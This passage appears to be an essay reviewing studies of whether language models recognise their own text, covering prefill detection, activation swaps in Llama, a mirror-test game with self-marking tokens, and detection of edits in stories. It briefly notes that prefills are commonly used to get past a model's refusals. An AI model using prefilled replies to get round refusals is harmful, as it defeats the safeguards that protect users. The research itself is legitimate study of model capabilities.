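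*A Mirror Test for LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues more generally that tests that insert something into a model's reply measure either how familiar the model is with its own conversational style or whether its developer trained it to watch for prefills. People often use prefills to get round a model's refusals. Style can't explain the result with Opus 4.1, because the word was the same with and without the vector. Training may well explain it, and the author himself suggests that the ability helps models detect prefills, but an ability that came from training can still be real.

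### Rejecting words in one's own style

*From Simulation to Enaction* goes further by using prefills that came from the same model. The researchers gave the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B open-ended requests. For example, they asked it to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, and made its answer begin with "Haggis is", the opening it had written when asked to describe haggis. The model then had to report whether someone had prefilled its answer.

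For five of the eight subjects tested, the model reliably reported short prefills, with a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. Haggis is a good answer to the request, and the model had written those words before, so a model that judged by style alone would have had little reason to report a prefill. The model presumably detected it because it wouldn't have picked haggis, or wouldn't have opened this particular answer that way.

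Llama's chat version has usually selected a topic by then. In all eight subjects, across 50 answers to each open request, it gave its most frequent topic more often than the base version did and chose from fewer topics. The researchers then replaced the stored activations for the user's request with those from the request to describe haggis, leaving the answer unchanged. The probability of reporting a prefill fell below 0.01 in four of the five subjects and to 0.16 in the other.

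Conversely, when the model had chosen its own topic, replacing the activations made it report a prefill that had never happened. This worked in all eight subjects at some point during the answer, but in only five when the replacement began with the first word.

Again, something other than an altered intention could explain this. The replaced activations also carry the request, so the model may have acted as though the user had asked about haggis. It would then treat "Haggis is" as normal and an answer about pizza as suspicious. The original verdicts are harder to explain this way, since nothing in the request ruled out haggis. They required some information about what the model would have said, whether stored or worked out again.

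### How intentions fit the two-part requirement

A match between a text and an intention is a relation, whereas length is a feature of the text alone. Nothing about the word "bread" itself marks it as foreign. Perplexity also depends on the relation between a text and a particular model, so it would be arbitrary to count perplexity as a cue and exclude the match with an intention. If a cue can be a relation of this kind, the two-part requirement also covers prefills.

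Assigning the text to an author is still a separate step here. A language model predicts the next word in anyone's text, and can register an unexpected word in a novel. Its predictions determine what the text says only in the assistant's reply. An unexpected word there is a sign that someone else wrote it, but the model still has to treat it as a sign of that. In Llama's chat version, a prefill on a topic it hadn't planned made the rest of the answer more uncertain in every subject. In the base version, the same prefills made the rest less uncertain, perhaps because they narrowed down an open question. Both versions responded to the prefill, but that response isn't yet a judgement about who wrote it.

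A model can check a text against its earlier intentions only within one conversation, because the activations that preceded the text are gone once the conversation ends. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* suggests that this kind of check might explain how self-recognition works, but the check can't explain how a model picks out its own summary in a new conversation.

The model's closest substitute would be to reread the original request and work out what it would have written. Perplexity calculated with the prompt carries enough information for this, but the chat version of Llama 3 8B showed little sign of using it. *From Simulation to Enaction* leaves open how models tell their own text from other text, but tentatively suggests a mixture of style, the assistant's character traits and stored intentions.

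### Making a mark

In the mirror test, a researcher secretly puts a mark on an animal's forehead and watches whether the animal touches it after seeing its reflection. *A Mirror Test for LLMs* describes a game based on this idea. On each turn, the model writes one token. On the next turn, it sees that token beside one from another source, labelled "Source 1" and "Source 2". The labels stay the same throughout the game, but the model has no record of which token it wrote. It has up to 20 turns and one guess at which source it is.

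A model could win the game by recognising its own taste in words. It could also use *marking*, writing something so unusual that only a player who wanted to be recognised would write it. Or it could pass itself a message over several turns, such as "I'm", "the", "mirror".

In the summary tests, the texts differ as a by-product of how the models write, and the difference may be too slight to detect. When a model marks its text on purpose, a good mark is impossible to miss, so the difficulty is almost entirely in working out who wrote it. The mark need not have anything to do with how the model normally writes. The model just has to realise that only the player who knows about the game has a reason to write something strange.

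In *LLM Self-Recognition*, the researchers made the mark and their classifier read it. In the mirror game, the model has to do both.

Claude Opus 4.6, with step-by-step reasoning, was nearly perfect when the other tokens came from fixed lists that various models had written. It still did well when Opus itself had written the list, and when another model tried to imitate it during the game. But it mostly succeeded without marking its output. It wrote ornate words such as "Kaleidoscope" and "Luminescence", then claimed whichever source had words that were more ornate or followed on from each other better. Its accuracy was no better than chance when the other source copied Opus's words one to three turns late, or when it faced a second copy of itself playing the same game.

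Opus 4.6 wrote possible marks less than 10% of the time, and they didn't reliably improve its accuracy. In the harder versions of the game, it used them more often and seemed to do better when it did, but each version had only 4 to 19 of them.

GPT-5.4 used marks over 70% of the time, but scored no better than chance whether or not it used them. In one game it wrote "sesquipedalian", "defenestration" and "zymoglyph", while the other source produced "Serendipity", "Aurora" and "Zenith". In its reasoning, the model wrote that one source used longer and rarer words, but concluded that it would more likely have written something like "Aurora", and picked the wrong source.

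This is as clear a case of detection without correct assignment as the base model's misreading of length. It is in some ways stranger, because GPT-5.4 had made the difference itself. In terms of the earlier toy calculation, *d* is close to 1 and *a* is about 0.5. GPT-5.4 made its mark in order to be recognised, but then judged the mark by what it would usually say.

Opus made a similar mistake in one game. It wrote "Quizzaciously" after planning to use something very distinctive, and then claimed the source that had written "Petrichor", because that fitted its idea of its own taste. In another game it got this right. It had written "Testing" and "Mirror", and concluded that those words looked deliberate and so must have come from the player who knew about the game. The assignment there came from working out who had a reason to write such words. (The companies don't release the models' exact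 reasoning, so these accounts may leave things out.)

The post concludes that even the best models fail the test. None of them tried to pass a message in any of the hundreds of games its authors read. There are at least two possible causes: a model might not think of leaving a mark, or it might leave one and not know what it means. Researchers could separate these by choosing an unusual word and having the model write it. If they then showed the model the two sources without saying which word they had chosen, it would have to interpret the mark to guess correctly.

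### Finding someone else's sentence

The opposite test removes most of the need to decide whose style a text is in. In *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text* (2025), Zhu, Bassman and colleagues had six models write stories, edited part of each story with the same or another model, and asked the original writer which part had changed. Over 36,000 stories, the models consistently beat random guessing. Their accuracy depended heavily on which models had written and edited the story. They did worse on longer stories, and changes near the beginning or end were the hardest to find.

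This mainly tests detection. The model has to find the part of the story that doesn't fit the rest, and it can do that without knowing that the rest is its own. An editor can often tell where a second author has added a paragraph to a manuscript, even if the editor wrote none of it.

Zhu and colleagues also found asymmetries, with one model better at spotting another's changes than the reverse. If detection depended only on how far apart two styles were, it should be about equally easy in both directions. The asymmetry could arise without self-knowledge, because one model may be better at detecting changes in general, or one may write so consistently that any change stands out.

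A simple control would be to give the same edited stories to equally capable models that had written neither part. If they found the changes as often as the original writer did, authorship would have given it no advantage. If the original writer did clearly better, some knowledge of its own writing might be helping, but it could also just be more sensitive to departures from a familiar style, without knowing whose style it is.

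When a model finds the changes it made to a story, it can't be relying on a style other than its own, so it must be noticing something else, such as a sentence that contradicts the plot.

### "That's what I just wrote"

In the simplest version of the mirror test for chatbots, someone copies the chatbot's last reply and pastes it back into the conversation as a user's message. Some models respond, without being asked, that the words are their own.

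In an online discussion of this test, critics pointed out that a very short program could pass it. The program prints some text, stores it, and prints "that's what I just wrote" if the user sends the same text back. It gets the answer right every time, although it has no model of itself.

The objection is a problem for the two-part requirement because the program seems to meet both parts. It detects a feature by checking whether the message matches its stored text, and it correctly claims authorship when it finds a match. It even meets the condition that a model's reading of a cue should change if its outputs change, because it would recognise whatever it had printed. If correct assignment means only that a feature reliably produces the word "I", the program recognises its own output.

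One answer is to accept that the program recognises its own output, but only to a tiny degree. Every case of recognition has some mechanism behind it. People recognise their mothers because neurons match patterns in a face, and that still counts as recognition. On this view, self-recognition is an ability that comes in degrees. The program can't recognise a paraphrase, or anything it printed before the stored text. A model that could identify its own writing in any format, and distinguish it from very similar writing by others, without a stored copy, would have far more of the same ability. If we also required a self-concept, we would need to explain what the model would do differently if it had one.

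The best reply is that the word "I" has no special role in the program, since its author could replace it with "Bob" and change nothing else. Chat models produce "I" much more fluently, but they learned the word from text in which people talk about themselves. Ackerman (2026), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, warns that models can give convincing introspective answers from what they have memorised, without any real self-knowledge. GPT-5.4 showed this problem in its game when it reasoned, in good first-person sentences, that it should leave itself a mark, and then disowned the mark three turns later.

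The animal test suggests a reasonable middle position. A chimpanzee that sees a mark in the mirror and touches its own forehead has used the reflection to learn something about its own body. It doesn't need the word "I", and it may not have much of a theory about itself. But the recognition affects what the chimpanzee does next, whereas the program's recognition of its text has no effect after it prints its sentence.

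The same standard could apply to language models. Suppose a model reads several unsigned messages, including one from an earlier conversation in which it promised to use only metric units. Researchers could then give the model a new task without asking who wrote the messages. If it kept its own promise more often than equally suitable promises in other models' messages, it would be treating the text as its own. The researchers would also have to rule out a preference for the wording or a habit of using metric units, which they could do by having the model write messages with different promises.

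For a link like this to exist, the feature that marks a text as the model's own would also have to affect other things the model does as itself. Saying "I" at the right time would not be enough. The self-recognition vector in Llama 3 8B is at best a crude example of such a link. If the link proved reliable, it seems fair to call it a minimal self-concept. It would not show whether the model is conscious, and it might be quite narrow, covering promises but not, for example, mistakes.

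Most tests in the literature record only whether the model claims the right text, which is not enough evidence for this stricter reading of assignment. A correct claim can still satisfy the two-part requirement as a test of the ability to identify one's own text. To show that the model also understands the text as its own, researchers would have to look at what it does after making the claim.
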